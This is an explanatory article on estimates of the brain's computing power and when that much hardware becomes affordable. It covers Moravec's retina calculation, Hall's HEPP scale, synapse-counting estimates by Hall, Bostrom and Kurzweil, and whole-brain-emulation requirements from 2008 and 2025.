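# When human-equivalent computing power becomes affordable: definitions, price forecasts and the dates around 2016

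## What human-equivalent computing power means

Human-equivalent computing power is the speed at which a computer would have to run to do what a human brain does. Since the 1970s, a few researchers and writers, most prominently the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, have used this quantity to estimate when machines will match human intelligence. Computing has become cheaper at a fairly regular pace for about a century. Anyone who can express the brain's speed in the units used for computers can therefore extend the price curve to the year when that much speed will cost a chosen sum, such as $1,000.

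Hardware suits this approach because it has a long record. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) plotted 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 and found that the computation a given sum could buy grew a millionfold between 1940 and 1980 alone. Nobody has a comparable curve for progress in understanding intelligence. Prices do sometimes rise. Graphics cards became 35% more expensive in three months of 2026, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), but a rise of that size is small compared with a millionfold fall over four decades.

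The method also assumes that the brain's work is a kind of computation. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, explicitly reasons that if the brain is something like a very impressive computer, it is natural to ask what happens once large projects can afford as much computation as a brain performs. One possibility Grace raises is that human-level AI arrives more or less at once.

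### Units of speed

The simplest measure of a computer's speed is the number of basic steps, or operations, it performs per second. Older writing on AI gives speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The first Macintosh, in 1984, ran at about half a MIPS. According to Moravec, 1 MIPS is enough for a robot to follow a white line by sight, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 10,000 MIPS to find three-dimensional objects in a cluttered scene. Kurzweil wrote in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* that it took ninety years before $1,000 bought a computer that ran at 1 MIPS.

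Newer writing mostly uses FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, explains floating-point operations as additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions on pairs of numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. A home computer performs roughly 5 trillion of them a second, according to Live Science's *Chinese supercomputer leapfrogs best US machines to be ranked world's fastest*. A trillion operations per second is a teraop, or a teraflop if they are floating-point operations. A thousand teraflops make a petaflop, and a thousand petaflops make an exaflop. Because the numbers grow so quickly, writers compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

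Forecasters tend to treat instructions, "operations" and floating-point operations as the same thing, though they are different. A single chip's speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it handles. StorageReview's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Review* lists that graphics card at 104.8 teraflops on 32-bit numbers but only 1.637 on the more precise 64-bit numbers that supercomputer rankings use. Carlsmith adds that a computer needs memory, and enough bandwidth to move data in and out of it, as well as arithmetic speed. These complications matter more when comparing two machines of similar speed than when comparing a machine with the brain, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of a thousand.

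### Moravec's argument that AI lacked computing power

In May 1976, at Stanford, Moravec first argued that AI needed more powerful computers. The standard computer in AI research was then the PDP-10, which cost about half a million dollars new. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, estimated that human nervous systems were about a million times as powerful, and attributed much of the field's disappointing progress to the gap.

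A revised version of the essay, Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, describes how a shortage of computing power limited his own research. He was writing a program to steer a vehicle by television camera. The computer needed several minutes for each picture, and he often had to wait for tens of pictures before he could tell whether a change to the program had helped. He could not reasonably try ideas that would have slowed it by another factor of ten or a hundred. He argued that researchers in this position spent their time looking for shortcuts "even where there is no evidence that they exist". He compared them with aviation pioneers who had feeble engines. With enough power, he argued, even a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the wing once they have some bad aeroplanes to learn from.

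He then estimated that $1 million would buy human-equivalent computing power in about ten years. At the time, about $1,000 bought a small computer with memory, somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. He thought a million of these would equal a human being, but $1 million bought only a thousand, so the price had to fall by a factor of 1,000. He expected the cost of computing to fall by a factor of 100 over five years, as cheap processors found a mass market, and by a further factor of 10 over the next five.

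Later forecasts of this kind have the same four inputs:

- the requirement, or the speed that the forecaster thinks human equivalence takes (for Moravec in 1978, a million small computers);
- the affordability threshold, the price at which the forecaster counts the hardware as affordable ($1 million);
- today's price-performance, the speed that a dollar buys now (one small computer per $1,000);
- the rate at which price-performance improves (a thousandfold in ten years).

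The date was too early, partly because of the rate. Twenty years later, by Moravec's own account, a machine of a few million MIPS still cost tens of millions of dollars. A million small computers of the 1978 type, at somewhat less than 1 MIPS each, would together have had rather less computing power than that machine.

AI researchers had also not benefited from the progress that did occur. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) recounts that their budgets shrank about as fast as computers became cheaper, so they went from using $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The typical AI program therefore ran on about 1 MIPS in both 1960 and 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. After 1990, the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and during those years programs began to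 read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

Moravec took this timing as support for his view. In a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec 1998), the economist Robin Hanson disagreed, pointing out that if a field is short of knowledge, there is no particular reason for its achievements to follow available computing power. The coincidence of the 1990s is suggestive, but better algorithms could have produced some of the same results.

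### The HEPP scale

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall named the requirement Human Equivalent Processing Power, or HEPP, in the 2007 book *Beyond AI*. Hall reprinted the passage in 2009 in *HEPP*, a post for the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit. To avoid strings of zeros, Hall rates brains and machines by the exponent of ten in their operations per second. A machine rated 12 performs 10^12 operations, or one teraop, per second, and each additional point means ten times as many.

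| Rating | Machine or level |
|---|---|
| −2 | A person calculating with pencil and paper |
| 3.7 | ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s |
| 5.5 | A classic Macintosh |
| 11 | A top-end personal computer of 2007; **Minsky HEPP** |
| 12.5 | Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer (at chess only) |
| 13.5 | **Moravec HEPP** |
| 15 | Roadrunner, a supercomputer IBM was planning in 2007 |
| 16 | **Kurzweil HEPP** |
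| 18.3 | LineShine, the fastest supercomputer in November 2026 |

All the ratings except the last are Hall's. LineShine's is based on the 2.198 exaflops listed for it in TOP500 (2026), the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers.

The three levels differ in what the machine has to do. At the Kurzweil level, engineers copy the circuits of real brains and simulate them down to the firing of neurons. Hall calls this the conservative baseline, "with every advance made the hard way". The Moravec level is based on the assumption that the brain does many things laboriously and that programmers can get the same results with more efficient algorithms. The Minsky level is named after the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who thought existing computers were already fast enough. Hall put a number on this opinion by using the computing power of a good PC of the day.

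Hall got the Moravec figure by averaging the 13 and the 14 he found in Moravec's books. Moravec's requirement had been rising for decades. The million small computers of 1978 rate just under 12, and his 1998 figure of 100 million MIPS rates 14, more than a hundred times as much computing power.

Minsky's and Kurzweil's levels differ by five points, a factor of 100,000. The three levels are estimates of different quantities. An earlier article, Hall's *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006), described Moravec's and Kurzweil's numbers as consistent because Moravec's applies to a program that models mental functions at a high level and Kurzweil's to a detailed simulation of the brain.

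Carlsmith goes further and doubts that "equivalent to the brain" has a clear meaning at all. The question of how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to, for example, has no answer until the person asking says more about what they want to know. Carlsmith prefers to ask what speed would be enough, given the right software, to perform any task a brain can perform. An answer would not establish the minimum speed needed. Similarly, if a bridge were made of 100,000 bricks, a builder would know that 100,000 are enough but might manage with far fewer.

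Even very large disagreements about the brain's computing power lead to only moderate disagreements about dates, because the computing power available at a given price grows exponentially. Hall states Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards denser and cheaper chips, as a gain of 2.5 points per decade at a constant price, where each point is a factor of ten. At that rate, Minsky's level and Moravec's are ten years apart, as are Moravec's and Kurzweil's. If the trend holds, an error of a factor of 100,000 in the estimated requirement shifts the forecast date by twenty years.

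The other inputs can shift the date by similar amounts. In 1998 Moravec chose $1,000 as the threshold because, he argued, humanlike machines make economic sense only when they cost less than humans. Hall's 2006 article also considers $1 million, since a company might pay that much for a good decision-maker. The article assumes a thousandfold gain per decade, which is faster progress than the 2007 book assumes, and at that rate the higher threshold brings the date forward by ten years. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* instead compares running costs, and defines hardware as human-level when it performs as many computations as a brain for no more than a brain costs to run.

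Even today's price-performance depends on which price you use. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, but the cheapest air-cooled versions were selling for at least three times that price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. A factor of three is about half a point on Hall's scale, or two years of progress at the rate in his book.

### Supercomputers, affordable machines and human-level AI

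A claim that computers have caught up with the brain may refer to any of three events, which can lie decades apart.

The largest supercomputer in the world may have reached the requirement. Japan's Earth Simulator, built to run climate models, reached the Moravec level in June 2002, when it took first place in the TOP500 ranking with 35.86 teraflops (TOP500, *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*). The K computer, also Japanese, reached the Kurzweil level in November 2011 with 10.51 petaflops, and was the first to pass ten petaflops (TOP500, *November 2011*, 2011). LineShine exceeds the Kurzweil level about 220 times. Moravec had expected supercomputers to reach the requirement early and thought it would make little difference to AI. He wrote in 1998 that nobody would tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar machine to produce one artificial person when millions of real people were available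 and physicists were waiting to use the machine.

Moravec was trying to predict when an ordinary laboratory or household could buy a machine with the same speed. A graphics card with a launch price of $549 in StorageReview's comparison runs at 30.84 teraflops on 32-bit numbers, almost exactly the Moravec level. The card came out in 2025, 23 years after the Earth Simulator, though there may be cheaper or earlier ways to get the same speed for a buyer with a different threshold.

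Human-level AI also needs software, and both of the best-known forecasters distinguished it from human-equivalent computing power. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023, but he did not expect truly human-level machines until 2029. He told Edge's *The Singularity* that many observers accepted the hardware forecast and that the software was "more controversial". Hall concluded in his 2006 article that a corporation with $1 million could already buy enough processing power for the more economical kind of AI, and added, "We only need to know how to program it."

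Machine learning makes part of that programming problem a hardware problem too. Developers train a system by running it many times, so a computer that can run the finished system may be far less powerful than the one needed to train it. Carlsmith notes that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games.

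## Estimates from the retina and from counting synapses

The classic estimates of the brain's computing power cover running a finished mind and leave out the computation needed to train one. Moravec worked out how fast a computer has to run to do the job of the retina, a small piece of nervous tissue, and scaled the answer up to the whole brain, which gives about 10^14 operations per second. Hall and others counted the signals that brain cells send one another each second, which gives 10^16 to 10^17.

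### Moravec's calculation

The retina is the layer of tissue at the back of the eye on which the lens projects an image. Biologists understand it unusually well, and by the 1990s roboticists had written programs that do similar work. According to Moravec, the retina is less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and contains about 100 million nerve cells. They condense the image into about a million signals, each carried by one fibre of the optic nerve. Each fibre carries information about one patch of the image, such as whether the light there differs from the light next to it (an edge) or has just changed (motion).

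The calculation has five steps:

1. The retina processes a million-point image about ten times a second, which makes 10 million edge or motion detections per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one comparable detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^7 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The human brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina.
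5. Matching the brain therefore takes 10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec later redid the fourth step by weight, in a passage that Hall quotes in the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*. The retina's processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much. The result is 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded up to 100 million.

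One of Moravec's earlier books had a lower figure, 10^13, according to Hall's Foresight Institute post. If Moravec used the same billion instructions per second for the retina in both books, he must have counted the brain as 10,000 retinas in the earlier one, instead of 100,000. Ten thousand is halfway, in orders of magnitude, between the brain's ratio to the retina in neurons (about 1,000) and in volume (about 100,000).

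### Scaling by volume or by number of neurons

The choice between these two ratios changes the estimate a hundredfold. A retinal neuron is equivalent to 10 instructions per second if 10^8 neurons perform 10^9. An average brain neuron is equivalent to 1,000 if 10^11 neurons perform 10^14. Moravec scaled by volume, and so assumed that a typical brain cell does a hundred times as much computing as a typical retinal cell.

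The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg questioned this assumption in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a set of comments opened by Robin Hanson, with replies from Moravec. Sandberg argued that tissues with different structures cannot be compared by volume, and that the brain's 10^11 to 10^12 neurons make it only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This looks like a slip, because his smaller ratios would lower the estimate, to between 10^12 and 10^13.

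Moravec replied that volume, or mass, is a far better guide to a brain's computing power than the number of cells. Two small neurons can evolve as easily as one twice the size, and the body uses the same resources either way, so he expected brains to do as much computation as possible per cubic centimetre. He added that a single neuron with ten thousand synapses, or connections to other neurons, might do the work of fifty neurons with fifty synapses each.

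This is a reasonable argument against treating all neurons as equal, but it does not show that all brain tissue computes equally densely. The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, contains three quarters of the brain's neurons but takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (polymath07, 2024), a review of Kurzweil's latest book. It would therefore do three quarters of the brain's computing if computation is proportional to the number of neurons, but only a tenth if computation is proportional to volume.

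Other writers have scaled by cell count and still ended up near Moravec's figure, but their reasoning does not support it. Merkle, in *Brain limits*, takes the brain to have 100 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina and arrives at 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second, which he calls good agreement with Moravec. That range requires the retina to perform 10^10 operations per second, ten times Moravec's value. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes Moravec's method as multiplying the computing power of one neuron by the number of neurons in the brain. With Moravec's own numbers, that calculation would have given 10^12.

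### Whether the retina is typical

Even if volume is the right measure, the retina may not be typical of brain tissue. In his Foresight Institute post, Hall says that it is probably highly optimised for its job, does not learn and, unlike the rest of the brain, does not consist mainly of bundles of wiring. He treats Moravec's figure as a reasonable upper bound and divides it by ten to get a lower bound, which gives a range of 10 to 100 teraops, or 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second.

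Two of these differences support a lower figure. If the retina packs in more computation than ordinary tissue, or if much of the brain is cable, then multiplying by the brain's full volume gives too high a total. The lack of learning supports a higher figure. A program that only detects edges does not have to change with experience, so the 1,000 MIPS excludes whatever computation the brain spends on learning. Hall writes in the same post that he thinks learning new concepts is what requires the brain's "extravagant computing resources". His factor of ten is best taken as a guess about how these effects balance.

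Moravec also could not tell whether his estimate was too high or too low. In his reply to Sandberg, he said that the retina may have evolved to pack in more computation than other tissue, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin. His estimate would then be too high. But it would be too low if the rest of the brain, which does not have to be transparent, had evolved better designs. Sandberg thought the estimate was more likely to be too low, because the retina is essentially flat, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that could have significantly more computing power.

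The figure of 100 instructions per detection is also questionable. It comes from Moravec's experience with efficient robot vision programs, so it depends on how good the programmers were and on whether the programs did everything the retina does. Moravec thought they did, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects". If the retina does another kind of processing, that would raise the estimate for the whole brain by the same proportion as the estimate for the retina. Sandberg also complained that MIPS figures depend heavily on the benchmark and the type of processor. Moravec answered that the benchmark suites he used usually agreed to within a factor of two, which is negligible here.

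An estimate based on a whole piece of tissue has the advantage of not depending on the details inside it. Another commentator, Paul Hughes, argued that microtubules, tiny structural tubes inside neurons, might take part in computation, which would raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had compared the output of the whole retina with the output of a program, so his estimate already included any contribution from microtubules.

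### The comparison with Deep Blue

Moravec also checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain against chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using special chips that processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked on the strange problems of chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. If so, the near-even match supports the estimate.

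Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency at chess. One thirtieth is possible, but so are many other values, and dividing 3 million MIPS by each gives a different figure for the brain. An efficiency of one third would give about 10^13 operations per second, and one thousandth would give 3 × 10^15. Efficiency also varies enormously between tasks. Moravec puts a person's ability to do general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second, so the efficiency for arithmetic would be below one in 10^14.

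Moravec noticed a second coincidence, this time in memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS. Computers have had roughly the same ratio throughout their history. He suggests this is because people configure computers to work on human timescales, and a machine with this ratio takes about a second to run through its memory once. The speed and memory estimates are therefore consistent with each other, but one byte per synapse is a rough assumption.

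### Hanson's questions about the use of the estimate

Hanson did not dispute the retina arithmetic. In his first comment, he asked whose computer is supposed to set the pace of AI. If it is the typical researcher's, he argued, AI would progress faster if a few researchers got supercomputers and everyone else lost their jobs. If it is the most powerful computer available to any researcher, Moravec needed to show how powerful that computer was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson based his point about knowledge on what researchers had chosen to study. Many had avoided chess, vision and speech, where progress had followed computing speed, precisely because speed seemed to limit these fields.

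Moravec replied that the field had never had the money for serious supercomputers, and that the special machines it did get were disappointing. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work out of it, while his desktop workstation ran at 20. Giving the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories to the other 1% would have multiplied the recipients' computing power by a hundred, equivalent to about seven years of progress, but he thought the political fallout would then have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's own reasoning, the remaining laboratories would have been better off even after such a cut.

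Ten days after the first exchange, Moravec proposed a small model. It has 1,000 researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and using a computer that costs the same. The computers start at 100 MIPS, their power at a given cost doubles every year, and full human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS. That is a millionfold increase, or about twenty doublings, so AI arrives in year 20. Firing seven eighths of the researchers and giving the rest eight times the computing power could bring that forward to year 17. Ten researchers with a $10 million supercomputer each would have enough power in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, because many advances depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

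Hanson answered that the model still lacked the most important numbers: how many trials are needed, what each one costs, and how the rate of trials depends on researchers and machines. He added that if a very large staff worked as efficiently as a small one, the best plan would be to stop research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people. Moravec had already conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 100 teraops, but he still thought computing power was the main constraint at the time.

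I think Hanson had the stronger argument. The model does not test whether 10^8 MIPS is the right requirement. And when Moravec used trial and error to explain why ten researchers would fail, he accepted a second limit on progress that cannot be measured from the retina.

### Counting synaptic events

The other method counts synaptic events and needs no working program. A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, which passes to other neurons through its synapses. Multiplying the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and the firings per second gives the number of synaptic events per second. If a computer needs one operation to reproduce each event, it must perform that many operations per second.

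In his Foresight Institute post, Hall adds exponents of ten instead of multiplying the numbers themselves. He estimates that the brain has at most 100 billion neurons (11), each with no more than 10,000 connections (4) and a top firing rate of 100 per second (2). The exponents add up to 17, which Hall lowers to 16 because all three numbers are maximums and the brain does not always run at full capacity.

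Bostrom assumes 5,000 synapses per neuron and about 5 bits per signal. Kurzweil assumes 1,000 connections per neuron in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, but he allows 1,000 calculations per event for a detailed simulation.

| Author | Neurons | Connections per neuron | Firings per second | Further factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 10^11 | 10^4 | 100 | Divided by 10 | 10^16 |
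| Bostrom | 10^11 | 5 × 10^3 | 100 | 5 bits per signal | 2.5 × 10^17, given as 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, detailed simulation | 10^11 | 10^3 | 100 | 1,000 calculations per event | 10^19 |

The number of neurons is the smallest problem with these estimates. *CS123, Intro to AI*, a set of course notes, gives 86 billion, which is close enough to 100 billion for this purpose. Hall's and Kurzweil's figures for the number of connections differ by a factor of ten. Bostrom also multiplies by 5 bits, which is hard to justify because a computer can handle a five-bit number in a single operation, but leaving out this factor only reduces his result to 5 × 10^16.

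The firing rate could be wrong by much more. All three authors use 100 per second, but Hall treats it as a maximum and Bostrom as an average. The course notes give a range from 0.1 to 200 firings per second. If that range is right, 100 is near the top, and it could be the average only if most neurons fired close to their limit most of the time. The total is proportional to the rate, so with Hall's other numbers unchanged and no further correction, an average of 10 firings per second gives 10^16, and an average of 1 gives 10^15.

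Hall's factor of ten is a modest allowance for using three maximum values. If the reduction is split evenly among them, each quantity averages just under half of its maximum, which for the firing rate is about 46 per second. The course notes conclude that the brain performs 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second, but multiplying the lowest values they list for neurons, connections and firing rate gives only about 10^13.

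The 100 can also be defended as an update rate. A simple simulation updates every connection at fixed intervals, whether or not the neuron has fired, so the computation it needs depends on the length of the interval. Bostrom notes that his figure corresponds to steps of 10 milliseconds, or 100 updates per second. A neuron's response can depend on the exact timing of the signals that reach it, and he thought steps of about 1 millisecond would capture nearly all of this but require ten times the computation. He kept his estimate because his other values already seemed too high. Software that skips silent neurons could avoid much of this computation, and the amount needed would then depend on the average firing rate again.

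### Kurzweil's 10^16 and 10^14

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 as the requirement for "functional simulation of all brain regions", which reproduces what each region does without modelling every cell. The detailed simulation needs 10^19. Kurzweil did not get 10^16 by counting synapses, although Hall ties the Kurzweil level to neuron-by-neuron simulation.

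In 2005 Kurzweil estimated the computing speed of the whole brain from three of its regions. Extrapolating from Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. A program by the researcher Lloyd Watts needed about 10^11 calculations per second to work out where a sound comes from as well as a person does. The auditory regions that do this contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain again comes to about 10^14. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum took 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron, which gives 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. Kurzweil then raised the figure to 10^16 as a precaution, and later explained that he had derived a speed of about 10^14 and used a range of 10^14 to 10^16 "to be conservative".

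Kurzweil took the agreement between the three results as evidence that the method works. Bostrom noted in a 2005 postscript that the work on hearing agreed with Moravec's figure. But the estimates from hearing and the cerebellum scale by the number of neurons, while the one from the retina scales by size. Scaling the retina estimate by neurons too gives 10^12, and the three results then differ by a factor of a thousand.

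Kurzweil has also used a figure that seems to come from counting synapses. He told Edge that the brain performs 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second, with a hundred trillion connections computing at the same time, which works out to 200 calculations per second for each connection.

In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil returned to an estimate of 10^14 calculations per second, as polymath07 points out. The book describes this as an old position. In a passage excerpted in Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil recalls arguing in a 1993 debate with Minsky that about that much computing power was needed to begin to emulate human intelligence. The change removes most of the difference between him and Moravec, placing Kurzweil at 14 on Hall's scale, half a point above the Moravec level. According to polymath07, Kurzweil also argues that if 10^14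 is too little, computers will soon afterwards be fast enough to simulate the proteins in every neuron. That argument makes the estimate less important to his forecast, but it doesn't show which figure is right.

### Efficient programs and copied circuits

Moravec's estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per neuron per second. Hall's count, before he reduces it, allows a million, for 10,000 connections that each carry 100 signals. Moravec acknowledged that 1,000 instructions are probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His estimate is for very efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of groups of about a thousand neurons and need not represent individual cells. Kurzweil makes the same point with medical implants that regulate insulin as a pancreas does, without simulating each pancreatic cell.

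Sandberg and Moravec disagreed about this in the 1998 commentary. Sandberg made a rough count that treated cortical columns, small groups of about 100 neurons, as single units. He assumed about 10^8 columns, each connected to 1% of the others, which gives 10^14 links. At 100 signals per second and one instruction per signal, this comes to 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec rejected the approach, writing that it is "the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". He thought the same amount of switching could produce very different amounts of useful computation, depending on how the parts are arranged.

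A synapse count may overstate the computing power needed by someone who wants to write an intelligent program by any available means, because it includes work that a computer may be able to skip. Bostrom gives the example of redundancy. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, whereas a computer with reliable parts could send the signal once. He therefore treats 10^17, which assumes no redundancy, as an upper bound and Moravec's 10^14 as a probable lower bound. He also doubts that the retina is more redundant than the cortex, because edge detection is a simpler task that evolution has probably optimised further. If so, it may be possible to reduce the cortex's computation by more than the factor of 1,000 between his two bounds.

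Someone who wants to copy the brain's circuits without understanding them can't make these savings, because they don't know which events to leave out. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a similar count of signals as a lower bound on the communication a computer would need to simulate the brain's connections and firing. For this approach, 10^17 is not a safe upper bound either, because one operation per event is enough only if neurons are simple. Bostrom's 2005 postscript mentions a much more detailed simulation that would need about 2 × 10^19 operations per second for a whole brain. He kept his original range in all four postscripts, the last from 2008, because he thought a simplified neuron would probably be good enough for intelligence.

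Building a human-equivalent machine with the lower amount of computing power therefore requires knowledge that nobody had when Moravec published the figure. Programmers could match the retina with 1,000 MIPS because they knew what it does, but they had no such description of most of the cortex. Bostrom expected that by the time researchers could connect simplified neurons into a working brain, they would also be able to replace groups of a thousand neurons with something that needs less computing power. But he noted that if they have to build a complete brain before they can work out these shortcuts, the first human-equivalent machine will need the larger amount, and only later ones will be able to run on the smaller.

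## Estimates from brain simulation, communication and physical limits

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail the model includes. A model that tracks only when each neuron fires needs less than one that also tracks the voltage along the neuron's branches or the chemistry inside it. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sorts such models into eleven levels and estimates the computing power for most of them. The report grew out of a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, held in May 2007.

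### The levels of emulation

A whole-brain emulation is a software model of one particular brain, which engineers would build from a detailed scan. If it works, it behaves essentially like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish it from a simulation, which only has to match the outward results, because an emulation also reproduces the internal causes. The builders need a list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next, but they don't need to know why a piece of cortex is arranged as it is.

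| Level | What the software tracks | Items to update | Operations per update | Updates per second | Total FLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking network | Firing of single neurons, state of each synapse | 10^15 | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10^15 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
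| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of about 100 chemicals | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

A spiking network model simulates the 10^15 connections between neurons. An electrophysiology model simulates the same number of compartments, which are short stretches of a neuron with their own voltage and ion channels (pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane). Each neuron has about 10,000 of them. A compartment takes a hundred times as many operations per update as a connection and is updated ten times as often, so the model needs a thousand times as much computation. A metabolome model has ten times as many compartments, and tracking each of the hundred chemicals in a compartment takes as much computation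 as a whole compartment did in the electrophysiology model, which multiplies the total by another thousand.

Two of the totals don't match the product of their factors. For the spiking network, the factors multiply to 10^19, ten times the printed figure. For electrophysiology, the original table assigns each compartment 1,000 operations per millisecond, which gives a total of 10^21 FLOPS, a tenth of the printed figure. An appendix counts the same 10^15 compartments at 1,200 operations each and arrives at 1.2 × 10^18, apparently because it leaves out the thousand milliseconds in a second. Including that factor gives about 10^21 here too. After these corrections, modelling ion channels takes a hundred times as much computing power as modelling spikes, instead of ten thousand times. Sandberg and Bostrom call their figures "quite debatable" and were not very concerned about such errors, because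 they estimated that needing ten times the computing power would delay affordable hardware by only about five years.

Which level is enough depends on what they call scale separation. An accurate model of a laser can describe the light as a whole and ignore the individual atoms. A turbulent fluid can't be modelled this way, because its small-scale motion affects the large-scale flow. If the brain has scale separation at the level of synapses, for instance, a simple rule for how a synapse affects signals can replace all of its chemistry. If the brain has no scale separation at any level, emulation is infeasible.

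Nobody knows where the cut-off lies. In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was levels 4 to 6, which correspond to 10^18 to 10^25 FLOPS in the table. Two participants were more optimistic about less detailed models. Two others thought the first emulations might have to include the states or positions of protein complexes, which would require 10^27 to 10^30 FLOPS. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute draws the level at random from a distribution centred near detailed electrophysiology, based on the workshop's consensus.

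A poll is a weak basis for a number that varies this much. Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, criticised its paper in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. He said the paper was not a real roadmap because it dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure. It did not address system identification, which is working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. Until neuroscientists can do that for neurons, they cannot tell which details a model can leave out.

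An emulated brain also needs a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating surroundings with realistic sights, sounds and textures would take several hundred teraflops, which they call a minuscule fraction of what the brain itself needs. That estimate is several times the computing power Moravec thought the whole brain needed.

### Emulation estimates since 2025

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) did not narrow the range in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They describe hardware requirements as "radically uncertain", for the same reason as before, and put the spread of the 2008 estimates at fifteen orders of magnitude, from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOPS.

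Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two cases in more detail. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up incoming signals, gradually lose charge and fire when they reach a threshold. Simulating such a neuron takes only 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. In the more complex case, each neuron has five compartments with ion channels, and its synapses briefly grow stronger or weaker with use. Five compartments are far fewer than the 10,000 in the 2008 table, but the researchers note that two to five are probably enough in many situations to capture how a neuron's branches interact with its cell body.

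Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain needs 0.3 to 4 million operations per second for each neuron and about 10^14 FLOPS in total, which a single graphics chip can deliver. At the same rate per neuron, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOPS. Elsewhere, though, they compare the requirement for a human brain to Colossus, the AI company xAI's cluster, which could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOPS. The gap probably comes from the synapses, since updating 10^14 of them every 0.1 milliseconds takes 10^18 updates per second. They expect event-driven programs, which skip silent synapses, to reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude, though by less in dense networks where many neurons fire at once.

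In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed raw computing power among the most likely obstacles to brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues think that the main hardware problems for mammal brains are now memory and the connections between chips. Processing power grew about 42,400-fold between the Earth Simulator in 2004 and El Capitan, an American supercomputer of the 2020s, but memory grew only 540-fold. Even a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the chip that is fast enough to emulate it has 0.288 terabytes.

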